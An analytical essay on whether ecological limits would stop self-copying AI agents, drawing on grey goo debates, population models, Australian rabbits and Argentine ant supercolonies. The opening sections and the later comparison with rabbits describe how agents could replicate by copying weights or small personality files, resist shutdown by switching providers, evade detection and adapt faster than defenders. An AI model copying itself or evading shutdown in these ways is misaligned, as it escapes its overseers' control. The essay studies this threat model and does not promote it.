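# Do ecological limits on living replicators apply to AI agents that copy themselves?

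## The claim that ecology limits every replicator

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself. Rabbits do so by breeding, and bacteria by dividing. A computer worm is a program that copies itself over a network from one machine to the next without a user's help. Some AI agents can now copy themselves too. Such an agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, move files and spend money as well as write text. It counts as self-copying if it can set up another running copy of itself without human help.

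Population ecologists study why the numbers of living things rise and fall, and for about a century they have worked on what stops a growing population. Some people find this work reassuring about AI. They argue that a self-copying agent would be one more replicator, so it would run short of something it needs, or rivals and enemies would keep its numbers down, as they do with rabbits. How much of this is right depends on what "limit" means and on how the agent copies itself.

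### Two ways for an agent to copy itself

A trained language model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers. An agent that copies itself whole has to move that file to another machine with hardware powerful enough to run it. The forum writer eggsyntax, in *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026), estimates that the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up roughly a terabyte. AI companies also guard their weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove that obstacle but still need powerful hardware.

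The other way requires copying far less data. OpenClaw is a free, open-source framework for running agents, and its agents differ from one another in about 50 kilobytes of text files that hold their personality and instructions. The model runs elsewhere, and the framework sends requests to a provider, which charges for the answers. To copy itself, such an agent uploads the text files to another server and starts the framework there. The files are about twenty million times smaller than the terabyte of weights.

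An agent that copies only its text files is cheap to replicate, but it depends on other companies. A hosting company can close the server, the model's provider can refuse the requests, and a payment company can freeze the money. The agent may be able to switch providers or move to an open-weight model, so *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that shutting such agents down could be anywhere from simple to very hard. An agent that carries its own weights escapes the provider's control, but every copy then needs expensive hardware. The same post compares the likely harm from text-file copiers to that of computer viruses. It rates escaped weights as worse because a model able to escape would be capable enough to make a takeover a real risk.

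Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a new member of a population only when another active system can help add more, so moving files alone does not enlarge the population. Members drop out when they exhaust their computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are detected and shut down.

### The claim in steps

Nobody seems to have written the argument out in full. Put together from its scattered versions, it runs roughly like this:

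1. A replicator needs resources to make copies and keep them going, and every resource is finite.
2. As copies multiply, each finds less, until losses match additions and growth stops.
3. Rivals already use the same resources, and enemies already attack whatever uses them.
4. Shortage, rivals and enemies have so far stopped every replicator before it did intolerable harm.
5. A self-copying AI agent is a replicator, and nothing about it suspends the first four premises.
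6. Such agents will therefore stop multiplying at a level people can live with, and nobody has to arrange it.

That conclusion can mean three things. The weak version is that growth stops at some level. The middle version is that it stops at a harmless level. The strong version adds that rivals and enemies already present stop it there, without any deliberate defence.

The weak version is close to trivial. The ecologist Turchin (2001), in *Does population ecology have general laws?*, treats an upper bound on population density as a founding principle of the field, partly because it is logically necessary. But a population of agents that stopped growing only after filling every suitable computer on Earth would still satisfy the weak version. People who worry about self-copying agents can therefore accept it, and it doesn't show that such agents are harmless. The dispute is over the middle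 and strong versions, which depend mostly on premise 4.

Premise 4 is a generalisation from experience, and that experience is mixed. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin described how only a few of the creatures born survive, while birds, beasts of prey and seasonal hunger destroy most of the rest. The strong version of the claim draws on this picture. Yet Darwin also observed that native species in every country had lost ground to introduced ones: "foreigners have thus everywhere beaten some of the natives". Ages of competition with one another had not protected these natives from newcomers.

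### The quarrel over grey goo

The argument that ecology limits every replicator is older than AI agents. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler warned that self-copying machines the size of bacteria might outcompete real bacteria and destroy the living world within days. The scenario became known as "grey goo", and the most common reply was that ecology would limit these machines too.

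The physicist Robert L. Park made that reply in Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* in November 2003. Park wrote that bacteria are already tiny machines that take their surroundings apart and build copies of themselves. Artificial ones would face the same limits: they could not travel far unless something carried them, and they would run out of raw material. A commenter in *Grey Vs. Blue?* (2006), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, gave the strong version of the claim, writing that cells are nanomachines and that competition from other cells, together with limited energy and trace minerals, keeps them from ever becoming grey goo. Another commenter thought that if grey goo were possible, it would have evolved already.

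Bacteria are an odd example to offer as reassurance, since by Park's own account they took over the world billions of years ago. Still, there is a serious argument behind the reply, which the blogger bhauth worked out in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023). Bhauth examines a series of proposed designs and finds that cells already make good use of the chemistry available at ordinary temperatures. Rigid diamond machinery would need a vacuum that a microscopic device could not maintain. Metal parts would corrode, and scarce elements would limit growth, much as a shortage of iron often limits algae.

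If that is right, it rules out grey goo. But the argument relies on the premise that evolution has had billions of years to find whatever works in cells. Even for cells, this is disputed. A commenter on another forum post, *Grey Goo Requires AI*, doubted that life is anywhere near the physical limits. A designer can also make changes that selection, working by small steps, never could, such as rewriting an organism's whole genetic code at once so that no existing virus can use it. For software, the premise is false, because no community of digital organisms has spent aeons adapting to data centres. The post by bhauth states explicitly that it does not rule out other ways for an AI to take over.

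The one substantial calculation in this debate supports less than people sometimes take from it. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how fast machine replicators could convert all living matter into themselves. With nothing in the way, a single machine that copied itself every 100 seconds would need about two hours. Freitas then added the obstacles one at a time:

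- **Distance.** Drifting on the wind from one release site, the machines would take about a month to cover the globe. From a million evenly spread sites they would take 40 minutes.
- **Materials.** Sulphur is scarce in living things relative to what early designs called for, and waiting for it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41.
- **Regrowth.** Plants would replace what the machines ate unless the machines removed more than somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year.
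- **Waste heat.** Building a kilogram of machine would release around 100 megajoules, and this turns out to be the tightest constraint.

The paper's best-known figure, from its heat calculation, is that replicators would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere if they kept global warming to about 4 °C to avoid being noticed. If they let the surface warm to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days on Freitas's figures. Either way, the heat limit doesn't save the biosphere. It does mean that the replicators would produce a detectable warning, and Freitas ranked human readiness to act on such a warning as the most important limit of all. So the paper supports the weak version of the claim, does not support the middle version, and contradicts the strong one, because safety still depends on people watching for the machines and destroying them.

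Peter McCluskey objected that even the heat limit may not protect anyone. A replicator could cut living matter into pieces, turn a tenth of it into copies and store the rest for later. The destruction would then spread roughly ten times faster than the waste-heat analysis suggests, because the heat limit applies to how much matter the replicator converts, not how much it destroys.

*Grey Goo Requires AI* argues that copying alone is not very dangerous, because people can collect and scrap unintelligent machines, and that the danger comes from intelligence. Its example is humanity, which it describes as a real grey goo made up of cooperative, resource-hoarding replicators that outwit whatever would hold them back. The post still predicts that even intelligent machines would run short of materials and energy, or that people would destroy them once they became a threat. In 2026, forum discussion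 included a more specific suggestion, that clumsy early AI replicators would use up the easy money that later, more capable ones would need.

Apart from Freitas's paper, the claim appears mainly in newspaper commentary, blog posts and forum comments. It could still be right, but supporters writing in these places have rarely had to say which version they hold.

### Growth and its ceiling

The mathematics is simple and helps to keep the versions apart. Turchin begins with exponential growth, which plays the part in ecology that inertia plays in physics: as long as conditions for each individual stay the same, a population grows or shrinks by a constant proportion. If N is the number of individuals and r the growth rate per individual, then

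dN/dt = rN

Conditions do not stay the same, because the growing population changes them. The simplest way to include crowding is the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which additions no longer exceed losses because resources have run short. While N is much smaller than K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches half of K, growth per individual has fallen by half, and at K it is zero. The population size plotted over time therefore forms an S-shaped curve.

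Real populations seldom follow the curve exactly. Turchin calls it a special case because it assumes that growth slows linearly and without delay as numbers rise. With a delay, a population can overshoot its ceiling and then crash. K can also depend on the population itself. In the simulations of *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), populations of artificial agents settled near a level set by the available resources, whether they started above or below it. But larger starting populations raised that level somewhat, because agents left usable material behind when they died.

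The principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species competing for a single resource cannot both persist at a steady level. It goes back to G. F. Gause's experiments in the 1930s, and Hardin (1960) presented it to readers of *Science* in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*. The principle supports the strong version less than it may seem to, because it does not favour whichever species arrived first. *Gause's Principle and the Effect of Resource Partitioning on the Dynamical Coexistence of Replicating Templates* applies it to self-copying molecules. In the paper's standard model, which holds the total population constant, the fastest replicator wins, so a newcomer that copies itself faster than the residents would displace them.

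Exceptions to this rule are also common in nature. The review *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* cites more than 150,000 species of plankton living together in the sunlit ocean. A 2026 study of reef fish, *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes Does Not Conform to Competitive Exclusion–Based Assembly Rules*, did not find the patterns that exclusion should leave. An occupied environment will therefore not necessarily keep a newcomer out.

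### When independent copies multiply

Before a ceiling matters at all, a population has to grow. Crawley and Tanaka give the condition for agents that act independently. During each interval, every agent makes one attempt to add copies. The attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ copies on average, and over the same interval a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. The population grows if

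κq > μ

Suppose each agent tries to copy itself once a day, one attempt in ten succeeds, each success adds three copies, and 7% of agents disappear daily. The population gains 0.30 agents per existing agent per day and loses 0.07, so it grows by 0.23 per agent per day and doubles about every three days. An agent lasts 14 days on average and produces about 4.3 copies in that time. This is its reproduction number, κq/μ, which must be above one for the population to grow.

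Population size does not appear in the condition, so the condition is the same for a thousand independent agents as for one. But if agents help each other, there can be an Allee threshold, a group size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Crawley and Tanaka also leave scarcity out of the basic model. They hold κ constant, which assumes that computers and credentials do not run short, and note that κ should vary with N if they do.

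Now put a ceiling over the example. Start with one agent, let the population double every three days while uncrowded, and set K at 1 million. The logistic equation gives the time to reach half the ceiling as

t = (doubling time) × log₂(K/N₀ − 1)

where N₀ is the starting number. The answer is about 60 days. With a ceiling of 10 million it is about 70 days, so ten times the room adds only ten days. On day 30 there are roughly 1,000 agents, a tenth of one percent of the lower ceiling, and crowding has had no noticeable effect. The population passes 10,000 at around day 40 whether the ceiling is 100,000 or 10 million.

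Changes in the loss rate have a much larger effect. If defenders raise daily losses from 7% to 18.5%, the doubling time goes from three days to six, and the population takes 120 days to reach 500,000. If they raise daily losses above 30%, the population shrinks. We therefore can't infer from the existence of a ceiling how fast a replicator will spread or how much damage it will do before reaching that ceiling. The damage depends on what each copy does, and a few thousand copies in the wrong places may be enough to cause serious harm.

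### Four questions for any case

Which version of the claim a real replicator supports depends on what slowed or ended its growth, and at what level. The cause cannot be identified from the growth curve alone, because shortage, rivals, enemies and human defenders all flatten it. The level matters because the middle version depends on whether growth ended at a harmless level, and harmless to whom. If engineers patched the machines or a government released a virus, the case is evidence for deliberate defence and against the strong version, even if the numbers levelled off neatly.

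The last question is whether the replicator can change the limit. The logistic equation treats K as fixed, which is reasonable for bacteria in a dish. An agent that can earn money, rent more machines or switch to another model may be able to raise its K. An agent that learns to avoid detection lowers its μ.

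## Rabbits in Australia and the fate of introduced species

Introduced species are a direct test of the strong version of the claim, because each arrives in small numbers where residents already use the food and space. The European rabbit in Australia is among the best documented cases, and for its first seventy years there it seemed to be good evidence that newcomers fail.

### Many imports, one invasion

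Five domestic rabbits arrived in Sydney in 1788 with the First Fleet, which brought the first British colonists. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 imports to the mainland before 1859, at least 30% reported as releases into the wild. Settlers commonly bred rabbits at home, and descriptions from the time mention tame animals with floppy ears and fancy coats. Most of the populations that got loose died out or did not spread.

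Then Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted rabbits to hunt on his estate near Geelong in Victoria, asked his family in Somerset to send some. By a relative's account, they could find only six wild rabbits, taken young from their nests, so they added seven grey ones that villagers kept in hutches. The 13 probably bred before or during the 80-day voyage, because 24 reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. Within three years the "Austin rabbits" numbered in the thousands, and in 1865 Austin reported killing 20,000 on the estate. Rabbits advanced about 100 km a year and reached the west coast by 1906. In 50 years they occupied an area 13 times as large as their native range in Spain and Portugal, the fastest colonisation on record for an introduced mammal.

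This release may have succeeded after so many had failed because the land had changed. Sheep and cattle farmers had opened up pasture, which fed rabbits, and had killed off predators. Alternatively, these rabbits may have been different from those released earlier. Alves and colleagues saw that the two explanations predict different genetic patterns. If a change in the land set off the invasion, many scattered local populations should have expanded at about the same time. If a new kind of rabbit set it off, rabbits across the country should descend from one release.

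The researchers compared the protein-coding genes of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France and domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group, though they came from places thousands of kilometres apart. The other five came from Sydney and a nearby national park and had separate origins. Within the large group, genetic diversity fell with distance from Austin's estate, as expected if a few animals at the front of a single expansion repeatedly founded new populations. The group also shared rare genetic variants with wild rabbits from south-west England, where Austin's family had caught theirs.

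An earlier genetic study argued for several introductions. Alves and colleagues reply that it had no samples from the European and domestic source populations, and that a large sample from Sydney may have hidden the pattern. They concede that finer sampling would probably reveal more local populations with other origins. The conclusion that most mainland rabbits came from a single source seems secure.

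Their explanation for its success, wild ancestry, is plausible but less certain. Breeding for tameness and fancy coats does not prepare an animal for life among predators. The timing in Tasmania and New Zealand also fits, since rabbits had lived in both places for decades without becoming a serious pest before their numbers exploded in the 1860s, around the time that animals with wild ancestry arrived. But the study doesn't identify the genes that mattered, and the changes to the land may also have been necessary.

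In 1858, seventy years of imports were weak evidence that Australia was safe from rabbits. Most of the imported rabbits had been domestic, and part of the protection came from predators, which farmers were removing for reasons unrelated to rabbits.

### What checked the rabbits

Drought and lack of feed killed rabbits in bad years but did not keep their numbers low enough for farmers to tolerate. Some farmers abandoned properties that rabbits had overrun. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, put the population before 1950 at probably hundreds of millions, and possibly ten times as many. It had risen markedly just after the Second World War, so it was still not at a stable ceiling ninety years after Austin's release.

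People reduced the number of rabbits by deliberately releasing a virus. Myxoma virus causes a harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, but in the European rabbit it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. Someone had suggested using it in Australia as early as 1918, but field releases in the 1930s failed in very dry country that lacked the mosquitoes that carry the virus between rabbits. Between March and November 1950, researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley, and the virus again seemed to die out. In December it reappeared and spread rapidly across much of south-eastern Australia. Floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, and landholders probably helped spread the virus by moving sick rabbits.

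The released strain killed up to 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Observers drove for days through country that had been full of rabbits and saw only occasional survivors. They guessed that tens of millions had died but warned that they had little basis for the figure.

Both the virus and the rabbits then evolved. A rabbit that dies quickly has little time to pass the virus to mosquitoes, so strains that killed more slowly spread better and soon displaced the original. The mildest strains also spread poorly, because the rabbits' immune systems cleared them. Strains that killed between 70% and 95% of laboratory rabbits were the most common for the next 30 years.

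Meanwhile the surviving rabbits bred, and later generations were more resistant to the virus. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took rabbits from each new generation and infected them with the same strain in the laboratory. Over seven annual epidemics the death rate fell from 90% to 26%. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, pooled 45 years of such trials. Resistance rose quickly, levelled off for ten years, and then rose quickly again when European rabbit fleas began to carry the virus. People had brought in the fleas to help the virus spread, and this seems to have made resistance increase faster.

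In 1952 the owner of a French estate infected two wild rabbits with the myxoma virus to clear his property of rabbits. The virus escaped and spread through western Europe despite strenuous efforts to contain it. Britain lost an estimated 99% of its wild rabbits. Milder strains and resistant rabbits followed, though more slowly than in Australia.

Even after rabbits had evolved some resistance, their numbers in the early 1990s were perhaps 5% of their former level in farming country and 25% in the drier rangelands, according to estimates that Kerr and colleagues cite. In 1995 a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, escaped from trials on an island off South Australia and cut numbers again, most sharply in dry areas. An enemy can therefore keep a population far below the number that food could support, even after the population has evolved some resistance. But people brought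 this enemy to Australia and worked to spread it, so the case is evidence that deliberate defence can work. Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

### How often introductions succeed

Rabbits might be an exception. The usual yardstick for introduced species is the "tens rule", which Williamson and Fitter set out in 1996 in *The Varying Success of Invaders*. Roughly 10% of introduced species establish themselves in the wild, and roughly 10% of those become pests. By this rule, an introduced species has only about one chance in a hundred of becoming a pest.

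The tens rule greatly underestimates how often introduced vertebrates succeed. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent and recorded which species people had introduced to the other, which of those had established themselves, and which had then spread. About half succeeded at each of the last two steps, so an introduced vertebrate had about a one in four chance of becoming invasive. People had introduced only about 5% of the native species to the other continent. Most species were absent there because nobody had moved them, so their absence is not evidence of resistance to invasion. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found success rates well above the tens rule worldwide, with mammals ahead of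 birds.

Plants come closer to the rule but still exceed it. Pfadenhauer and Bradley used distribution data on more than 12,000 species and found that on average between 17% and 25% of established alien plants become invasive, according to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from their research centre, NE CASC. The share was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands.

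All these success rates are probably too high, perhaps by a lot, because failed introductions often go unrecorded and successful ones are usually noticed. If so, people also made many more attempts than the records show.

Whether an introduced species establishes itself depends heavily on how many times people introduce it and how many individuals they release, which ecologists call "propagule pressure". Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, describe the number of individuals released as a consistent predictor of establishment. Jeschke and Strayer (2006), in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, knew of no other factor with a consistently strong effect. For example, according to *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes*, hunters released red foxes near Geelong on at least five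 occasions between 1845 and 1873 before they took hold, and Australia now has more than 7 million.

Some simple probability shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 90 attempts have a 60% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. The 1% is only illustrative, since the tens rule counts species and not releases. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it takes about 30,000 attempts to reach 95%. That many attempts would be impossible for people shipping rabbits, but feasible for anyone who needs almost no resources for each attempt.

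The same formula limits what we can conclude from a run of failures. If 90 identical attempts have all failed, we can be about 95% confident that p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, is below 3.3%. That is reassuring if only a few more attempts are coming, but not if thousands are. The formula also assumes that every attempt is alike, and Austin's rabbits differed from the earlier ones. Alves and colleagues conclude that the number of introductions mattered largely because it raised the odds that the right kind of rabbit would eventually arrive.

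Even a few animals can establish a population. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* describes five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, whose descendants colonised the European continent in less than three decades. But it also cites a worldwide data set in which 744 of 1,466 bird introductions, or 51%, failed to establish a population.

### Whether residents keep newcomers out

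We can't tell from success rates alone why introduced species fail. A species may fail because the climate is wrong or because too few animals survive the journey, and neither cause involves rivals or enemies. The strong version needs evidence of biotic resistance, which occurs when species already present hinder a newcomer.

Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, pooled published results to measure how much competitors, diversity, plant-eating animals and soil fungi in the resident community held back alien plants. All except the fungi made it much harder for newcomers to establish themselves and grow. Residents made individual newcomers less likely to establish themselves and limited the abundance of successful invaders, but there was little evidence that they ever repelled an invasion completely.

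This is the most useful finding here for judging the claim about AI agents. It gives the middle version some support, since rivals and enemies lower the level at which an invader's population settles. It counts against the strong version, because residents rarely kept invaders out, and an invader can still do harm at a lower population.

A later review appears less favorable to biotic resistance. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) collected 371 tests of six hypotheses and scored each against common criteria. Only 29% of the 129 tests of biotic resistance supported it. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it might, because the review covered the narrower idea that ecosystems with more native diversity resist invaders better than those with less. Residents may well hinder newcomers even if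 a richer community does so no more than a poorer one. The review still matters for the strong version, which often rests on the assumption that a crowded, varied environment protects itself. Jeschke and colleagues warn against that inference and argue that diverse ecosystems need protection from invaders too.

Enemy release is the advantage an introduced species gains by leaving its predators, parasites and diseases behind. Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, counted the diseases of 473 European plant species that had become naturalised in the United States. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungi and 24% fewer kinds of virus infected each species there than in Europe. The species that had lost more of their diseases were more widely reported as harmful.

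Other evidence is more mixed. The 2012 review covered 106 tests, mostly of land plants, and 54% supported enemy release. One difficulty is that a newcomer loses old enemies but also meets new ones. Levine and colleagues found that resident plant-eaters held back alien plants as effectively as resident competitors did, which is not what enemy release predicts. Some later field experiments found that native plant-eaters suppress alien plants, while introduced plant-eaters help them spread. Myxomatosis is an extreme example of a new enemy, because European rabbits had no history with the virus and no defence against it when it arrived.

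Support for both hypotheses weakened as studies accumulated. The share of favourable tests was 5 percentage points lower in the later half of the studies for biotic resistance and 10 points lower for enemy release. Part of the decline may come from journals preferring early results that confirm a new idea. The best supported of the six hypotheses, that invaders already present make it easier for others to follow, was supported in 77% of 30 tests and counts against the strong version.

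### From rabbits to software agents

Like the rabbit introductions, an AI agent's attempts to spread can be repeated and varied. Each attempt takes far less effort than an 80-day voyage. An agent that copies itself by uploading a few text files can try thousands of times, and whoever runs it can change the files between tries. A long record of clumsy agents failing to spread would therefore resemble the record of domestic rabbits before 1859, and would be weak evidence about how the first agent that differs in the right way would do.

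The internet also lacks enemies adapted to self-copying agents. Security software and the fraud teams at hosting companies attack unwanted programs, but they developed against other threats, and an agent that rents a server and pays its bill may look like an ordinary customer. They could still hinder it, as resident plant-eaters hinder plants that are new to them.

Other features do not carry over to AI agents. A rabbit needs certain plants to eat and a climate in which its young survive, and it cannot change these needs within its lifetime. An agent that can switch suppliers has no fixed diet or climate range. The muskrats' range in Europe widened by about the same distance each year, so people could predict where the animals would arrive next. An agent does not have to spread outward from where it started, because software can copy itself to another continent as easily as to the next room.

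Defenders are faster as well. In Australia, thirty-two years passed between the first proposal to use myxoma virus and the epidemic of 1950, which still depended on a wet summer. A company that notices an agent misusing its service can close the account within hours and block every copy that uses the same credentials. An agent that can edit its own instructions could respond just as quickly by trying a new version the same day, whereas the rabbits at Lake Urana took seven breeding seasons to become resistant.

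## Argentine ants, whose colonies do not fight each other

Members of one species usually limit each other's numbers more than other species do, because they need the same food and shelter, catch the same diseases and often fight over territory. A kangaroo eats some of the grass a rabbit needs, but another rabbit needs all the same plants and also competes for burrows.

The standard model of competition adds a rival species to the logistic equation. The growth rate per individual is then

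r − aN − cN − bM

where r is the growth rate without crowding, N is the size of the population and M is the number of rivals. Textbooks combine a and c, but here it helps to separate them. Each added member of the species slows growth by a because it uses up food and space, and by c because it fights. Each rival slows growth by b. In this model two species can live together at steady numbers only if, on balance, they hold back their own kind more than each other. Otherwise one displaces the other, so species that have long been neighbours tend to be species that limit themselves.

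Without rivals, growth stops when N reaches r/(a + c), because each added individual makes conditions slightly worse for the others. If fighting and shortage matter equally, ending the fighting doubles that level, but growth still stops there because the shortage remains.

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, shows what happens when colonies mostly stop fighting each other. It is native to the Paraná river basin in South America, and trade has spread it around the world. *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile* (Angulo, Guénard and colleagues, 2024) reports introduced outdoor populations in 40 countries.

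### Colonies thousands of kilometres long

In many ant species, colonies defend their territories against other colonies of the same species. Argentine ants do so in their native range, where workers from nests less than 100 metres apart may attack each other. In southern California, such fights are rare even between nests more than 100 km apart, according to *Loss of Intraspecific Aggression in the Success of a Widespread Invasive Social Insect* (Holway, Suarez and Case, 1998). Biologists call a large network of nests whose workers do not fight each other a supercolony.

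Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, collected ants from 33 places along about 6,000 km of coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. They put two workers from different places in a small vial and watched for ten minutes. Ants from 30 of the places belonged to one supercolony and did not fight each other. The other three places, in eastern Spain, made up a second supercolony. When workers from the two supercolonies met, 98% of the encounters ended in death. Ants from the two supercolonies still killed each other when the test was repeated 18 months later, by which time every worker had hatched in the laboratory under the same conditions. The ants must therefore recognise each other mainly by inherited cues.

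Other continents also have very large supercolonies. In *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, Moffett (2012) reports lengths of 1,000 km in California and 2,800 km in Australia, and suggests that the Californian supercolony might contain a trillion ants.

Neil Tsutsui and colleagues proposed in 2000 that the ants had lost their aggression by accident. If only a few founders reached a new continent, their descendants would carry few versions of the genes behind the recognition cues, and ants from different nests would treat each other as nestmates. Giraud and colleagues doubted that there had been so few founders. At 17 variable stretches of DNA, ants in Europe had only 28% fewer variants than ants in Argentina, and simulations suggested that at least 6 to 13 queens had arrived. Within the main supercolony, ants that differed more genetically were no more hostile to each other.

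Giraud and colleagues suggested that natural selection had removed the variety instead. Introduced ants had left parasites and competitors behind, so their nests became crowded and they met neighbours more often. A colony with the most common cue would get into fewer fights, lose fewer workers and grow faster. Rare cues would gradually disappear until all the colonies in a region shared the same one.

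Both explanations assume that the ants changed their social life after leaving South America. The three researchers who wrote the 2002 paper later helped to show that this was probably wrong. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, studied four native and six introduced populations and found supercolonies in Argentina too, typically 25 to 500 metres across. Earlier researchers had seen these supercolonies fight each other and concluded that native colonies were separate families. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the ants did not have to become more peaceful, because conditions abroad allowed a few supercolonies to grow so large that most of their members live far from any border with a hostile supercolony.

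### Fighting and growth in the laboratory

Peaceful borders and dense populations might occur together without one causing the other, so Holway and colleagues tested the connection. They took ants from six sites in southern California and set up 44 colonies, each with three queens, 500 workers and about 50 eggs, larvae and pupae. They used plastic tubes to connect each pair of colonies to a shared arena, which held all the food. In six pairs, the colonies came from different sites and fought; in nine, they came from different sites and did not fight; and in six control pairs, they came from the same site.

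Workers in the hostile pairs often fought to the death. Mortality was highest at first and fell once the borders had settled and guards stood at the tubes leading home. But the hostile colonies continued to collect less food, because a smaller share of their workers foraged. Every ten days the researchers left 15 dead fruit flies in each arena for 15 minutes, and the hostile pairs carried off fewer of them than the other pairs did.

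After about ten weeks, the peaceful pairs had about twice as many workers and more than three times as many young as the hostile pairs. In 10 of the 15 peaceful pairs, including controls, queens from both colonies were living together.

Five of the six hostile pairings included ants from one site in Temecula, and none of the nine peaceful pairings between sites did. Something about the Temecula ants other than hostility could explain part of the difference between the two groups, and the only check on this was a single control pair from that site. The experiment is good evidence that peace speeds growth. But the colonies received regular meals and had only ten weeks to grow, so the experiment did not measure how much peace raises the level at which growth stops.

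In the wild, this growth helps the ants against other species. Holway and colleagues note that Argentine ants are smaller than many of the Californian ants they displace and win fights by outnumbering them. The number of native ant species in one invaded area fell from 23 to two over eight years, the University of Illinois News Bureau reported. That counts against the strong version of the claim, since the native ants were established competitors and still lost.

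### The collapse in New Zealand

Heat, dryness, competitors and food supply still limit Argentine ants, even though their colonies do not fight each other. The ants cannot survive above about 38–40 °C and need moist ground. Angulo and colleagues cite a retreat in northern California after four years of extreme drought. Some strong native competitors also slow the ants down (biotic resistance). *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* cites evidence that the ants eat more animal prey at the front of an invasion than in places they have held for longer, apparently because they use the prey up.

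Argentine ants were first found in New Zealand in 1990. Meghan Cooling and colleagues studied 150 sites with records of the ants and reported in 2011 that they had vanished from 40% of the sites. Many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests across several hectares to one or two small nests. Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, puts the average survival time of a population at 14.1 years, and a few years longer in warmer, drier places. In Auckland, the ant communities at sites where Argentine ants had disappeared were indistinguishable from those at sites Argentine ants had never reached.

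If these populations collapsed on their own, they are good evidence for the middle version of the claim, at least for effects on other ants. The Argentine ants declined without an organised campaign against them, and their competitors came back.

Other New Zealand scientists did not believe the ants were dying out. In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), Darren Ward argued that the ants had most likely moved, because nests and trails often shift with small changes in local conditions. Householders and pest controllers had also removed ants from some sites. Searchers using current methods had only a 50–60% chance of finding the ants where they were present.

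The last objection is serious. If all 150 sites had still had ants, and Cooling's team had a 60% chance of finding them at each, the team would have missed them at about 60 sites, the same number it reported empty. A survey that returns only to known infestations can also record lost populations but not new ones. But missed ants do not easily explain why so many surviving populations had shrunk, or why other ants had recovered. Pest control could explain both, but then people would have caused part of the decline. Ward thought it dangerous to wait a decade or two for the ants to disappear.

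Nobody has established the cause of the decline. The researchers suspected a disease, according to the Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand*. Felden and colleagues (2024) explain that invading ants might be especially vulnerable to disease because they live at high density, vary little genetically and may have weaker immune defences. Another possibility is that the ants ran out of prey.

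Argentine ants depend on their numbers to compete for food, which could worsen a decline from any cause. A sparser population loses food to other ants and becomes sparser still. The ants may therefore have an Allee threshold.

### Booms and busts elsewhere

Biologists have seen collapses or steep declines in nearly all the major invasive ants. *Collapse of the invasive garden ant, Lasius neglectus, populations* (2016) describes cases from four European countries in another species that forms supercolonies.

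Disease is the proven cause of collapse in at least one species, the tawny crazy ant. In *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, researchers followed populations for years and found that infection with a microsporidian, a single-celled parasite related to fungi, drove them to local extinction. They then used the parasite to eliminate two large populations. The natural collapses are evidence that an enemy can destroy a cooperative invader without human help. The deliberate eliminations resemble the release of myxoma virus against rabbits, because people chose the target and spread the disease.

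Southern California's Argentine ants have not collapsed. Menke and Holway resurveyed 145 locations after 12 to 14 years and found that the share with Argentine ants had fallen only from 85% to 79% (*Historical resurvey indicates no decline in Argentine ant site occupancy*). So the 14-year population lifespan found in New Zealand does not apply everywhere, even to this species.

Busts may also be less common than they appear. Researchers often measure a bust as the drop from the highest recorded population to a later low, but any population that fluctuates will fall below its highest point. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* tested this measure on simulated data and found that it greatly exaggerates how often busts happen and how severe they are. Many causes can also produce the same rise and fall, so the pattern alone does not reliably predict what will happen next.

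### Why the ants cooperate

Because Argentine ants cooperate, fighting among themselves does not limit their numbers. Food and climate still do, and disease may become a greater danger because it can spread between nests that exchange workers and between ants with similar defences. Whether copies of an AI agent would gain the same advantage depends partly on why the ants cooperate.

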